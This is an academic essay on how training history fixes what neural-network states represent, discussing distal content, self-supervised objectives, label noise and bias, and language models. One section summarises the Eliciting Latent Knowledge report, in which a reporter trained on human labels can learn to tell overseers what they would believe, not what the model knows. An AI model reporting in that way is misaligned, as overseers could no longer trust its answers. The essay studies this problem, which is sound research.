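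Peter Schulte objected in 2018 that this can make a state represent too remote a cause. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that snap only at red ones. The toads evolved this habit because they need potassium. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so the toad's state would represent potassium. Neander, however, wants perceptual states to represent visible surface features.

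The same thing happens with W. The network responds to width by responding to ruler divisions. But training kept the response to width because wide lesions are more often malignant, and tumour growth is part of what makes a lesion wide. The asymmetry is a reason to take W to represent something about the mole rather than the pixels, but it isn't a reason to choose the mole's width over its malignancy.

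### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte keeps Neander's framework but also requires that a constancy mechanism produce the state. The toad's cells fire for an object 1 centimetre high whether its image on the retina spans 2 degrees or 32. He argues that only the object qualifies as a normal cause of the firing, because no single retinal pattern is present every time.

Schulte adds two conditions. Naturalness requires choosing the least disjunctive of the normal causes, which rules out "this retinal pattern or that one or that one". Immediacy requires choosing the nearest among equally natural causes. The toad's state is therefore about the red speck rather than the potassium, and W is about the mole's width rather than the malignancy that causes it.

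Garson makes three objections to Schulte. First, a constancy mechanism is only one way of mapping many inputs to one state, and he finds no argument in Schulte for preferring it to Dretske's broader requirement, which also covers an animal that detects a snake by sight, sound and touch. Second, the naturalness condition seems ad hoc to him because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content. Third, the choice between redness and potassium concerns which property the toad attributes to the insect, so a solution to the problem of distal content need not settle it. He recommends incorporating Dretske's solution into Neander's theory.

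Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail, and that Dretske's alternative faces an empirical problem and a problem with response functions that change. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, describes an experiment that illustrates the difficulty with such changes. Researchers trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some neurons came to respond to cats. When they then trained the monkeys to sort by a different feature, such as long legs, some of the same neurons responded to that feature. Usher thinks a historical theory should probably say that these neurons still represent cats. A historical theorist can answer that the later training is also part of the neurons' history, but then has to specify how much later training is needed to change the content.

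Engineers can feed the same artificial network images, sound and text, so there is little reason to require a mechanism within one sense. Garson's broader version therefore seems to fit artificial networks better. But Balthazar raises a difficulty for both versions.

His first condition is that the proximal patterns must have varied during the animal's evolutionary history. Suppose an animal has a constancy mechanism, but its ancestors lived in such uniform surroundings that each distal property always reached them by the same proximal pattern. The pattern was then present on every occasion that mattered to selection, just as the distal property was, so the animal's ability to cope with variation makes no difference. Similarly, if the hospital had taken all the training photographs from one distance, each width in millimetres would always have produced the same width in pixels. W could then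 be about either width, even if the finished network could cope with other distances.

Balthazar's main objection applies even when conditions do vary. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both how much light falls on the surface and what fraction it reflects, so white paper in dim light can send the eye the same amount as grey paper in bright light. To separate these entangled quantities, a visual system has to rely on assumptions. Balthazar considers a simple mechanism that takes the brightest region to be white and judges the others in proportion. Surface A reflects all the light and B reflects half:

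| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B middle grey |
| Half as bright | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B middle grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B white, A greyer |

The mechanism achieves constancy when the light dims evenly, because A still sends the eye twice as much light as B. But this ratio is a feature of the light at the eye. Every time the mechanism correctly produced its "white" state, both a white surface and a region brighter than the rest were present, so the history supports both contents equally. Under the uneven lighting, the state is false if it represents a white surface and true if it represents a brighter region.

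W has the same problem, because the lesion's width in ruler divisions stays the same when the camera moves. Schulte could reply that the distal property is more natural than a relation between parts of an image. Balthazar denies this for colour. Spatial and causal relations are among the most natural there are, and a surface's effect on light also depends on relations between the energy levels of its electrons. We could appeal instead to the surface's general disposition to reflect light, but that looks disjunctive because very different physical structures can produce it.

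This reply is less convincing for width, which is hardly a disjunctive property. But a ratio of two lengths in an image isn't disjunctive either, so if W relies only on the ruler, naturalness doesn't decide between the pixel content and the distal content. If W also relies on skin lines, the pixel content becomes "so many ruler divisions or so many skin lines", while the distal content is still just the width. Dretske's many routes therefore support Schulte's naturalness condition. We could find out how many cues W uses by editing photographs to shrink only the ruler and checking whether W still follows the true width.

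### Is the content about the training data?

A network's training examples shape its weights and so help explain why its states have the content they do, but the states need not be about those examples. Ancestral toads that snapped at worms got fed, which helps explain why certain cells in a living toad represent worms, or worm-like shapes. The cells don't represent the worms those ancestors ate. When they fire, the toad turns towards something in front of it, and whether they are accurate depends on what is there now. On theories like Schulte's, a state's normal causes are causes of the same type as those that operated when the mechanism acquired its function, so they can include things the toad encounters today.

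In the same way, the training photographs can explain why W is about widths without W being about the photographs. If representations were about the training data, some familiar criticisms of networks would be hard to understand. M became active for 92 photographs labelled malignant and 54 labelled benign, which gave an output of 0.63. If the hospital had left out half of the 54, the output would have been 92 out of 119, or 0.77. If the output were about the collection, it would be exactly right in both cases. Yet engineers would say that the smaller collection is unrepresentative and that 0.77 is too high, which assumes that the output concerns patients outside the collection. This criticism is evidence of what engineers want from the output, which may differ from what training made it about, but the distinction between the training examples and cases outside them also matters for animals.

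Artiga and Sebastián discuss predators that avoid both honeybees and droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Even if droneflies trigger the predator's state more often than bees do, the state still seems to be about bees, just as the alarms of Papineau's cautious monkeys seem to be about eagles. Artiga and Sebastián remark that if content depended on how common each insect was, we could change an animal's mental state "by simply killing some bees". Similarly, deleting photographs from a collection should not, on its own, change what a network's states are about, although it can make them less accurate.

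A representation is more plausibly about the data when the training task is about the data. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that the lists of numbers some programs learn for words represent facts about the contexts in which the words appear. An image network that has memorised a photograph may likewise have a state that means only that this photograph has appeared again.

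### Learning from altered and incomplete images

Millikan answers the problem of distal content by appealing to what a system needs to succeed. A frog's prey-catching system succeeds only if there is food, so its representations are about food rather than the retinal image or reflected light. This answer is harder to apply to self-supervised learning, because the target comes from the image itself. What counts as success, and so as an error, depends on the objective.

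One common method matches altered views of the same image. The program takes a photograph and makes two versions of it, for instance by cropping it in two places and shifting the colours. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, and the program scores how similar the lists are. In the contrastive form of the method, it also compares them with lists for other photographs. Suppose the similarity score is 2 for the matching version and 1 and 0 for versions of two other photographs. The loss is minus the logarithm of the matching version's share after each score *s* becomes e^*s*:

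−ln(e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)) = −ln 0.665 ≈ 0.41

If the matching score rises to 4 and the others stay the same, the loss falls to 0.07.

The loss therefore rises when the network gives different lists to two versions of one photograph, or similar lists to different photographs. This standard applies to photographs rather than the things in them, so if the collection contains two photographs of the same mole taken a week apart, the loss penalises the network for giving them similar lists.

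The method creates something like constancies and exercises them throughout training, as Balthazar's condition requires, but the engineers choose which constancies it creates. If the program changes colours at random, the network's states become less sensitive to colour, even though colour may matter to a dermatologist. Some of the altered pictures also don't match any real change in lighting.

Another method divides a photograph 224 pixels on a side into 196 square patches, hides, for example, 147 of them, and gives the network the other 49. The network outputs values for the hidden pixels, and the loss is the average squared difference from the true values. Suppose that, given the visible patches, a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the network outputs 0.2, its average loss is 0.18, because it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 0.6 the other half. If it outputs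 0.5, its loss is always 0.09, which is the lowest average loss possible, although the pixel is never 0.5.

The loss is also the same for a photograph of a mole and a photograph of a good painting of a mole if the pixels match. A state that represents the mole's shape can help predict pixels, because the shape explains why the shading on one side goes with the shading on the other. But if responding to the shape is only a means of predicting pixels, Neander's distinction between means and ends no longer clearly favours the shape, because the network uses the visible pixels to respond to the mole and uses that response to match other pixels.

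Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory, which Usher discusses, suggests a way to favour the shape. Ryder holds that cells in the cortex learn to respond to properties that occur together, and so come to correspond to the source of the correlation. On this view, a state that predicts hidden shading is about the shape that produced the shading on both sides. Usher objects that the general function of predicting does little to fix the content. With different initial connections, the same cell could have come to match a different kind of thing and predicted equally well. The state may still have distal content, but we have to look at what each state came to track during learning, since all the states in the network share the function of prediction. The source of a correlation may also lie outside the scene, as when a camera's bluish tint makes distant patches of a photograph correlate.

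### Predicting the network's own representation

A third method trains the network to predict a list of numbers for the hidden part of an image or video, instead of its pixels. The program keeps two copies of the network. The first processes the visible part, and a small additional network uses the result to predict the list. The second copy processes the whole image or video and computes the actual list for the hidden part. The loss is the difference between the two lists. The program adjusts the weights of the first copy to reduce the loss, and the weights of the second move slowly towards them. For example, if a weight is 3.00 in the first copy and 2.00 in the second, and the second moves 1 per cent of the way at each step, it becomes 2.01 after one step.

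An advantage of this method is that the network needn't predict every hair or pore. But the two copies could learn to give the same list for every image. The predictions would then always be perfect and the loss would be zero, but the list would carry no information about any image. Engineers call this collapse. To prevent it, they rely on the slow-moving copy, which the program doesn't adjust directly, or they add a penalty when the lists for different images vary too little.

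A network that hasn't collapsed can fail, on any particular occasion, a prediction standard it helps to produce, although a collapsed network meets its own standard perfectly. The network makes its prediction without the hidden part of the input, while the target depends on what that part contains. If the prediction fits a smooth border and the hidden patch shows a ragged one, the predicted list differs from the target list, and the network can't change the target for that patch in time to avoid the mismatch.

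Over many steps, however, the network influences what counts as a mismatch. If the target copy gradually stops distinguishing patches with hairs from patches without them, the loss from unpredicted hairs disappears even though the network has become no better at predicting hairs. So such a network can be wrong about the features its states distinguish, but its loss doesn't treat failing to distinguish a particular feature as an error. The penalty against collapse forces the network to distinguish some features but doesn't determine which ones.

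The most proximal thing the prediction could be about is now the target copy's state rather than the pixels, but we still have to ask what that state is about. Agreement between the copies can't settle this, because the copies also agree in a collapsed network, which gives the same output for every input.

### What such networks encode about the world

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has about 7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.7 billion images. It learned to match its outputs across altered views of the same image and to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for hidden patches. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a single linear layer to estimate depth from the network's states. On indoor photographs with sensor-measured distances, the typical error was about 0.31 metres, compared with 0.37 for its predecessor. The states therefore carry considerable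 information about distance in the scene, even though the self-supervised training used no depth labels. But the probe does not show that training kept the states because they carried this information.

The training gives some reason to doubt that the original objective selected for depth. In long runs, the representations of individual patches, on which depth estimates depend, got worse as training continued. The engineers had to add a loss term that kept the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the network. If the original objective had selected for depth, it is hard to see why more training would have damaged these representations.

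Tests on video bear more directly on the standard set by training. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict its own representations of hidden parts of videos. They gave it pairs of videos in which one video showed something impossible, such as an object that vanishes while behind a screen. The network succeeded on a pair if the mismatch between its predicted and computed representations was larger for the impossible video. It succeeded on 98 per cent of the pairs in a set called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50. Networks that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, scored much closer to chance. Most models tested on IntPhys 2, a harder set released later in 2025, scored at about chance, while people got nearly all of it right.

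The measure of surprise in this experiment is essentially the training loss, so the result shows that the learned standard applies to events the network had not met. It also shows that the state can't simply represent the pixels currently shown, because the prediction depends on the object even while the screen hides it. If the state's content is about pixels, it would have to be about how the whole video unfolds.

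But IntPhys consists of computer-generated videos, and there is no object behind the screen in either version. If the network's states are about physical objects, they are inaccurate even in the possible videos, so the difference in surprise between the two versions can't be a difference in accuracy about a real object. This doesn't rule out content about objects, because a rendered ball may be to the network what the cardboard strip is to the toad, a stimulus that resembles the normal cause closely enough to produce the same state. In the natural videos used for training, appearances unfolded as they did because there were solid objects, and the objects unify a vast variety of pixel sequences, which is Dretske's and Schulte's reason for preferring distal content. The experiment is compatible with distal content, but equally compatible with content about appearances, since objects and appearances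 go together in the training videos.

Systems that act offer a better chance of separating these candidates. Engineers trained V-JEPA 2, a 2025 successor to V-JEPA, on more than a million hours of video. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot arm's movements change the representation of a scene. To pick up an object, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the one whose result is closest to its representation of a picture of the goal. It picked up objects this way with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Even if the representations match, the gripper will miss a cup that is somewhere else.

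V-JEPA 2 succeeded at grasping after its weights had been trained, and the training loss had measured only how well predicted representations matched computed ones. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, requires, much as Dretske does, that training or some other form of selection kept a state for the information it carries. A network that takes in pixels therefore needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels, and attaching a robot body afterwards doesn't supply that history. They see a better case in recent models trained on a combination of images, language and the robot's own movements, because this training keeps some states for helping to choose actions with the right effects. If training adjusted the weights whenever the gripper missed, it would help correct a state that misrepresented where the cup was, even if the network had predicted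 the image perfectly.

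## Human labels: the property or the labeller's verdict

A robot's training can use feedback from the world, since a gripper that reaches for the wrong place grasps nothing, but the feedback for the hospital's network comes from people. A dermatologist's verdict usually depends on the disease, and both the verdict and the network's output depend on how the lesion looks. M, the state that becomes active for most of the photographs labelled malignant, could therefore be about the disease, the dermatologist's verdict, or the appearance that leads to the verdict.

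Recall the 100 photographs so alike that the network gives them all the same output. Dermatologists labelled 70 of them malignant, and the loss was lowest at an output of 0.7. Now suppose that surgeons remove all 100 lesions and that biopsies find cancer in 55. The dermatologists recognised all 55 cancers but also called 15 benign lesions malignant. An output of 0.55 would match the frequency of the disease:

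| Output for all 100 photographs | Average loss against the dermatologists' labels | Average loss against the biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

If a network already gives 0.55, the upward pushes from the labels total 70 × 0.45 = 31.5 and the downward pushes total 30 × 0.55 = 16.5. They balance only at 0.70. Training therefore replaces an accurate estimate of how likely the disease is with an accurate estimate of how likely the labeller is to diagnose it.

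Suppose a network can tell the photographs apart, and let state D be active for exactly the 55 cancers and state V for exactly the 70 lesions labelled malignant. A network that relies on V can bring its loss on these photographs close to zero. A network that relies on D can be confident about the 55 cancers, but the best probability of malignancy it can give the other 45 is one third, because 15 of them are labelled malignant. Its average loss is about 0.29, so training will strengthen the connections behind V.

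This shows what M will come to correlate with when the labeller's verdict and the disease diverge, but a state need not be about whatever it correlates with most closely. On Shea's account, what M is about depends on which of its correlations most directly explains the network's success in training.

### The child who learns to clap

One of Shea's examples seems to favour the labeller's verdict. A child learns to clap because a parent smiles when the child does it, and learns not to clap at dinner. On Shea's account, clapping now has the function of making the parent smile, whatever its evolutionary background. The smile reinforced the clapping, and he calls why smiles reinforce anything "a further question". Similarly, he holds that when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, the pressing acquires a function, although it does nothing for the rat's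 survival or reproduction.

If we put the label in place of the smile, we get an argument about M:

1. Learning gives an output the function of bringing about the outcome that directly reinforced it.
2. In the hospital's training, that outcome was a match with the label.
3. The label records a dermatologist's verdict.
4. So the output has the function of matching the verdict that a dermatologist would give.
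5. M represents the condition whose correlation with M most directly explains how the network performs this function.
6. That condition is the verdict, since M's correlation with the disease helps only because dermatologists tend to recognise the disease.

The textbook definition of supervised learning that Butlin quotes supports the second and third premises. Under this definition, an unknown function generated the answers in the training set, and the system has to find a function that approximates it. In the hospital, that function is the dermatologists' judging, mistakes included. The word "directly" in the first premise also favours the verdict. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it goes on reaching, but Shea counts only getting the grape as a direct contribution. A correct diagnosis affects the network's weights only indirectly,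 through the label.

One reply is that the hospital uses these labels because they track the disease. It asked dermatologists rather than passers-by because dermatologists' verdicts depend on what is wrong with the skin.

This reply looks stronger if the child learns a word instead of a gesture. Suppose the parent smiles whenever the child says "dog" with a dog in view. By Shea's reasoning, saying "dog" has the function of making the parent smile. But it would be strange to conclude that the internal state that makes the child say "dog" represents the parent's opinions, because the child gets smiles by detecting dogs. So one can accept that the network's output has the function of matching verdicts and still deny that M is about verdicts. The algorithm that best explains how the network matches them might infer the disease from the lesion's appearance and then the verdict from the disease,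 with M representing the disease.

That works well unless the parent makes mistakes that the child could learn to predict. If the parent also smiles when the child calls a fox a dog, a child who uses the word for both animals will get more smiles than one who uses it only for dogs. Similarly, V served the network better than D because the dermatologists' 15 mistakes had something visible in common. A direct route from appearance to verdict therefore explains the network's success better than a route through the disease.

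One could also defend the reply by pointing out that the hospital would have thrown the labels away if they had turned out to be unrelated to biopsies. This isn't enough by itself, because Shea bases functions on what happened, not on what would have happened, so the defence depends on whether anyone actually compared the network with biopsies. If, for example, the hospital trained five networks, compared each with 200 biopsies and kept the best, then that network's agreement with biopsies helps explain why it is in use, and Shea's provision for copying and differential success could give it the function of detecting disease.

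### Errors without a pattern

How labels go wrong makes a large difference to what a network learns from them. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, started with correctly labelled images and added, for each one, a fixed number of images with labels drawn at random. They then tested the trained networks on images with correct labels:

| Images | Random labels for each correct one | Accuracy |
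|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | Over 90% |
| Small photographs in 10 categories | 10 | Over 85% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories | 5 | Over 70%, if the right category need only be among the network's top five |

With 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 digit labels were correct, because some random labels are right by luck. Chance alone would give about 10. Rolnick and colleagues argue that the network still learns because random labels push the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the pushes from the small surplus of correct labels add up. The surplus also has to be large enough in absolute terms. To reach 90 per cent on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty.

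Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a precise limit on this tolerance. If there are *K* categories and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, certain networks approach the best possible classification as the data grow, provided the chance of a wrong label is less than (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten digits the limit is 0.9, and in the hardest digit experiment the chance of a wrong label was about 0.89.

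These networks' outputs complicate the conclusion that their states are about digits and not about labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a picture of a 7 carries the label 7 about 10.9 per cent of the time and each other label about 9.9 per cent of the time. Loss is lowest when the outputs match these frequencies, so a perfectly trained network would give the right digit the highest probability, but its probabilities would match the corrupted labels. If the output is read as a statement about what the picture shows, 10.9 per cent is far too low for an obvious 7.

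The internal states that produce these outputs are better candidates for having content about digits. They have to distinguish sevens from other digits, because nothing else in the picture helps to predict the label. If such a state were about the label on the particular image, it would be wrong nearly nine times in ten, so the state's accuracy could hardly explain the network's success. But the state could be about the label that people most often give to similar pictures. Random errors leave that label the same as the true digit, so we cannot use them to tell which of the two the state is about.

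Random errors also could not have produced the hospital's 70 malignant labels. If dermatologists mislabelled one lesion in five at random, they would call 44 of the 55 cancers and 9 of the 45 benign lesions malignant, for a total of 53. Any random error rate below one half moves the total closer to 50. To get from 55 to 70, the dermatologists must have called benign lesions malignant more often than they called cancers benign.

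### Errors with a pattern

Rolnick and colleagues also tested label errors that favoured particular wrong answers, with 20 bad labels for each good one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. But in these tests the wrong label depended only on which digit the picture showed. People who label photographs tend to mislabel particular kinds of picture, and a network can learn which kinds.

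In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for such mistakes in ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid reviewers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about 6 per cent were wrong, or 2,916 labels out of 50,000.

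They then compared 34 trained networks on the ImageNet pictures for which the reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original, mistaken labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The large networks had apparently learned which kinds of picture people mislabel, and how. They can't have memorised the mistakes, because they had not trained on these pictures.

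We would expect this if the larger networks' states had come to follow labellers' verdicts instead of what was in the pictures. But the rankings hardly changed on the whole test set, because the corrected pictures made up only about 3 per cent of it. Northcutt and colleagues also could not tell whether the networks had learned the mistakes from their training labels or whether engineers had, over the years, favoured designs that scored well on this test set. The comparison may have favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, such as ResNet-18, because the algorithm had used ResNet-50 to propose each corrected label. The corrected labels are also verdicts, and experts who spent 67 seconds on each picture, instead of the reviewers' 5, decided more often that neither the old label nor the proposed one was right.

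The gap between label and property is easier to measure with separate evidence about the property. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had such evidence for an algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm uses a year of insurance records to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Its inputs do not include race. Health systems treat the predicted cost as a measure of medical need, so the label is a stand-in for need and not a labeller's judgement of it.

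Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the score that leads to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers attribute this difference to obstacles to getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

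They also trained new predictors that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. If the original score is about cost, it is accurate for both groups, but if it is about illness, it is too low for Black patients. The clapping argument implies that it is about cost, because training reinforced matching costs. A good estimate of cost would also produce the same pattern of mistakes about illness. But sicker people usually cost more, so most patients' scores fit either interpretation. The two can be clearly distinguished only by comparing groups in which the link between illness and cost differs.

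*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using a measure based on how learnable each group's data are. Among the patients ranked at highest risk by predicted total cost, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. When patients were ranked by predicted chronic conditions instead, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hospital could use such a measure to choose between labels before relying on either, but only if someone has already collected the better label.

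Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that if a label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally improve predictions of the truth. If the errors are systematic, an extra input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the truth. They illustrated this with data released by Obermeyer's team, training two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

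The rulers in the hospital's photographs could have the same effect. Suppose that 40 of the 100 similar photographs show a ruler, and that seeing one makes dermatologists more suspicious. They call 36 of these lesions malignant, and 34 of the 60 without a ruler. Biopsies find cancer in 55 per cent of each group, so the ruler carries no information about the disease. A network that can see rulers will give 0.90 to the first group and 0.57 to the second. Its average loss against the labels falls from 0.61 to 0.54, but its loss against the biopsies rises from 0.74 to 0.85. If the engineers crop the rulers out, the output returns to 0.70 for both groups. This is still too high, but it no longer depends on something that affects only the verdict. Whether a state can follow the disease or the dermatologists' verdict therefore depends partly on what the network can distinguish in its inputs.

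### Labels that are always wrong in the same way

Suppose the hospital's dermatologists consistently mistake seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, for cancer and label every photograph of it malignant. Training makes M active for both cancers and keratoses. If M is about malignancy, it is wrong about every keratosis, but it is difficult to derive this from a theory based on training history.

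Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises this problem for theories on which a state represents what it detects or correlates with under certain favoured conditions. Teleosemantic theories are among them. Mendelovici starts from the difference between a reliable test and a valid one. A college admissions test is reliable if the same people get about the same scores each time, and valid if the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. It could be reliable without being valid. Similarly, a mental state could misrepresent in the same way every time. Perhaps objects don't have the colours that we see them as having, and our experiences of red respond to something else, namely how surfaces reflect light. Her argument against the teleological version runs roughly as follows:

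1. Suppose a state represents property P but always occurs in the presence of a different property, Q.
2. The state is useful because it is consistent. You can find your car by looking for something red, even if nothing is really red.
3. It was useful to our ancestors for the same reason, and it occurred in the presence of Q then too.
4. According to the theory, a state represents whatever was present when it was useful to our ancestors.
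5. So the state represents Q, and it is accurate, which contradicts the supposition.

Theories of this kind can explain occasional mistakes, such as taking a fat horse for a cow. They can also explain consistent error when circumstances have changed, so that a state that used to correlate with P now correlates with Q. Mendelovici objects that such consistent error would be unstable, because the correlation with Q is useful and later generations would inherit a state that represents Q. She adds that Dretske's account of learning faces a similar difficulty, because a state can acquire the function of indicating P only if P caused it at some point.

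The mislabelled keratoses fit her argument closely. Papineau's cautious monkeys gained nothing from their false alarms, so only eagles explain why the alarm survived. But in the hospital's training, M lowered the loss just as much when it became active for a keratosis as when it became active for a cancer, so nothing in the training history makes a response to a keratosis a failure. On a function-based theory, M therefore represents something like "cancer or keratosis", or "lesion that a dermatologist would call malignant", and it is accurate about both kinds of growth. The instability also appears here. If the hospital first trained the network on biopsy-confirmed labels and then switched to the dermatologists' labels, M would misrepresent keratoses when the new labels began to strengthen its response to them. After enough retraining on the dermatologists' labels, mistakes included, M would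 be accurate again, but about a wider category that includes keratoses.

One could accept this result. If a clerk reversed all the labels, so that every cancer was labelled benign and every harmless growth malignant, the trained network would sort lesions perfectly. Anyone who knew about the reversal could use it safely. It is natural to say that this network represents the disease correctly and that the hospital misreads its output. The network trained on mislabelled keratoses could likewise be accurate about a category the hospital has no word for.

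Mendelovici objects that such replies would let us infer that objects really are coloured just from the fact that our experiences of colour are useful, which she thinks a theory of representation should not settle. She also argues that reliable misrepresentation can explain a mixture of success and failure. We can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its heaviness, but we might wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. Recognition works because we respond consistently to how strongly the Earth attracts the book. The inference fails because we represent heaviness as belonging to the book itself.

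M shows no such mixture, because it affects only one output, and that output matches the verdicts. Suppose the engineers now freeze the weights that produce M and use M to train a further output that estimates from patients' later records whether a growth will spread. Only the cancers can spread, but M does not distinguish them from keratoses, so the new output will be too high for keratoses and too low for cancers. This begins to look like Mendelovici's pattern, with M useful for one purpose and misleading for another, but M could equally be representing a coarse category accurately. If the engineers unfroze the weights, the new loss would push the network to separate the two kinds of growth, and the evidence of misrepresentation would disappear.

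A simpler way to allow for consistent error is to appeal to what the dermatologists mean by their labels. By "malignant" they mean cancer, so they are wrong when they apply the label to keratoses. If the network's output inherits the label's meaning, the output is also false when it classifies a keratosis as malignant. The loss cannot give the output that meaning, though, because the loss only compares numbers.

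### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers have met the same difficulty as an engineering problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks normal to a person, but the predictor's internal states may carry information about the theft, because this information helps it predict the video in such cases.

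To extract this information, engineers could train a second network, the reporter, to take the predictor's internal states as input and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The labels would come from people who have examined the evidence. Two different kinds of reporter could do well in training. A direct translator gives the answer that fits the predictor's information about the diamond, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person would reach from the video. They agree whenever people judge correctly. When the thief has left a picture in place of the diamond, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes".

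Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and a trick fooled the labellers in 10 of them. Each reporter assigns probability 0.99 to its own answer. The human simulator always agrees with the labels, so its average loss is about 0.01. The direct translator has a loss of about 0.01 on 990 cases and about 4.6 on the other 10, for an average of about 0.06. Training would therefore favour the human simulator, just as it favoured V over D. If the engineers use only cases in which people are certain to be right, the two reporters have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

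Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to make training favour a reporter that translates the predictor's internal states over one that simulates a person, and described a possible case in which each would fail. One way is to penalise complicated reporters. But if the predictor's states are organised very differently from human concepts, translating them may be more complicated than simulating a person. Tuning language models on human ratings raises a similar worry, since raters can reward only what seems good to them.

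It follows from the argument about clapping that, if the reporter's function is to match people's answers, the human simulator performs it perfectly when it answers yes about an empty vault. If its answer instead inherits the meaning of the labellers' "yes", the answer is false. Both descriptions fit the same weights and behaviour, so choosing between them would not make the reporter more useful to the vault's owner. Training favours the direct translator only if the labels in at least some difficult cases depend on the diamond in a way that the thief's picture cannot affect, just as a biopsy result depends on the tissue and not on how the mole looks.

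## Predicting text: words or the world

The first stage of training a language model uses no human judgments as labels. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, and the logarithmic loss uses the writer's next word as the label. The loss never compares the model's output with what the word is about.

Suppose a model trained this way has an internal state, S, that becomes active when a text mentions a rash. A user types "There is a red rash on my calf", S becomes active, and the model continues with advice about creams. But the red patch is ink from a marker pen. S is accurate if it is about the words on the screen or what people tend to write after them, but inaccurate if it is about the user's skin.

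### What next-word prediction requires

In 2021 Butlin drew a line between language models and chatbots that would settle the case of S. His example of a language model was GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and learned from hundreds of billions of words. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it.
2. The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole, because they carry information that helps the system behave as it is supposed to.
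3. GPT-3's function is to produce likely continuations of a text.
4. For this it needs information only about language, such as which words the text contains, in what order, and which words usually follow.
5. So GPT-3 represents the words "skin" and "rash", but not skin or rashes.

A chatbot that gives medical advice could be different, even if it too takes in and produces only text. Its function is to work out what is wrong with the user and recommend what to do. It would most likely do this by building a representation of the user's symptoms and history, and its recommendation will tend to be right if that representation is accurate. The chatbot's counterpart of S could therefore be wrong about the user with ink on the calf.

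GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly without seeing any examples first, which might be taken to show that it knows things about the world. Butlin replies that when GPT-3 names Richard I as the king before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard, or it may represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. One reason to prefer the second explanation is that we can expect GPT-3 to reproduce common misconceptions. People also use GPT-3 to answer questions, but on Butlin's view this doesn't affect its content, which depends only on the function that guided its makers in shaping it, and people found other uses later.

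The arithmetic of the loss supports his point about misconceptions. If 70 of 100 training texts about whether a cream cures rashes give the popular but false answer "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Likewise, the hospital's loss was lowest at 0.7 for lesions that dermatologists had called malignant 70 times in 100.

But this concerns the output, and S is an internal state. Suppose that 70 of the texts come from a chat forum, where "yes" appears 66 times, and 30 come from medical journals, where it appears 4 times. A model that distinguishes the two sources can lower its average loss from 0.61 to 0.27. In the journals, a state that tracked whether the cream really works might help to predict the answer. The model would still write "yes" when continuing a forum post, because most forum posters do. So a model could represent the facts and still reproduce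 misconceptions, though it could predict the texts equally well by tracking what journals tend to print.

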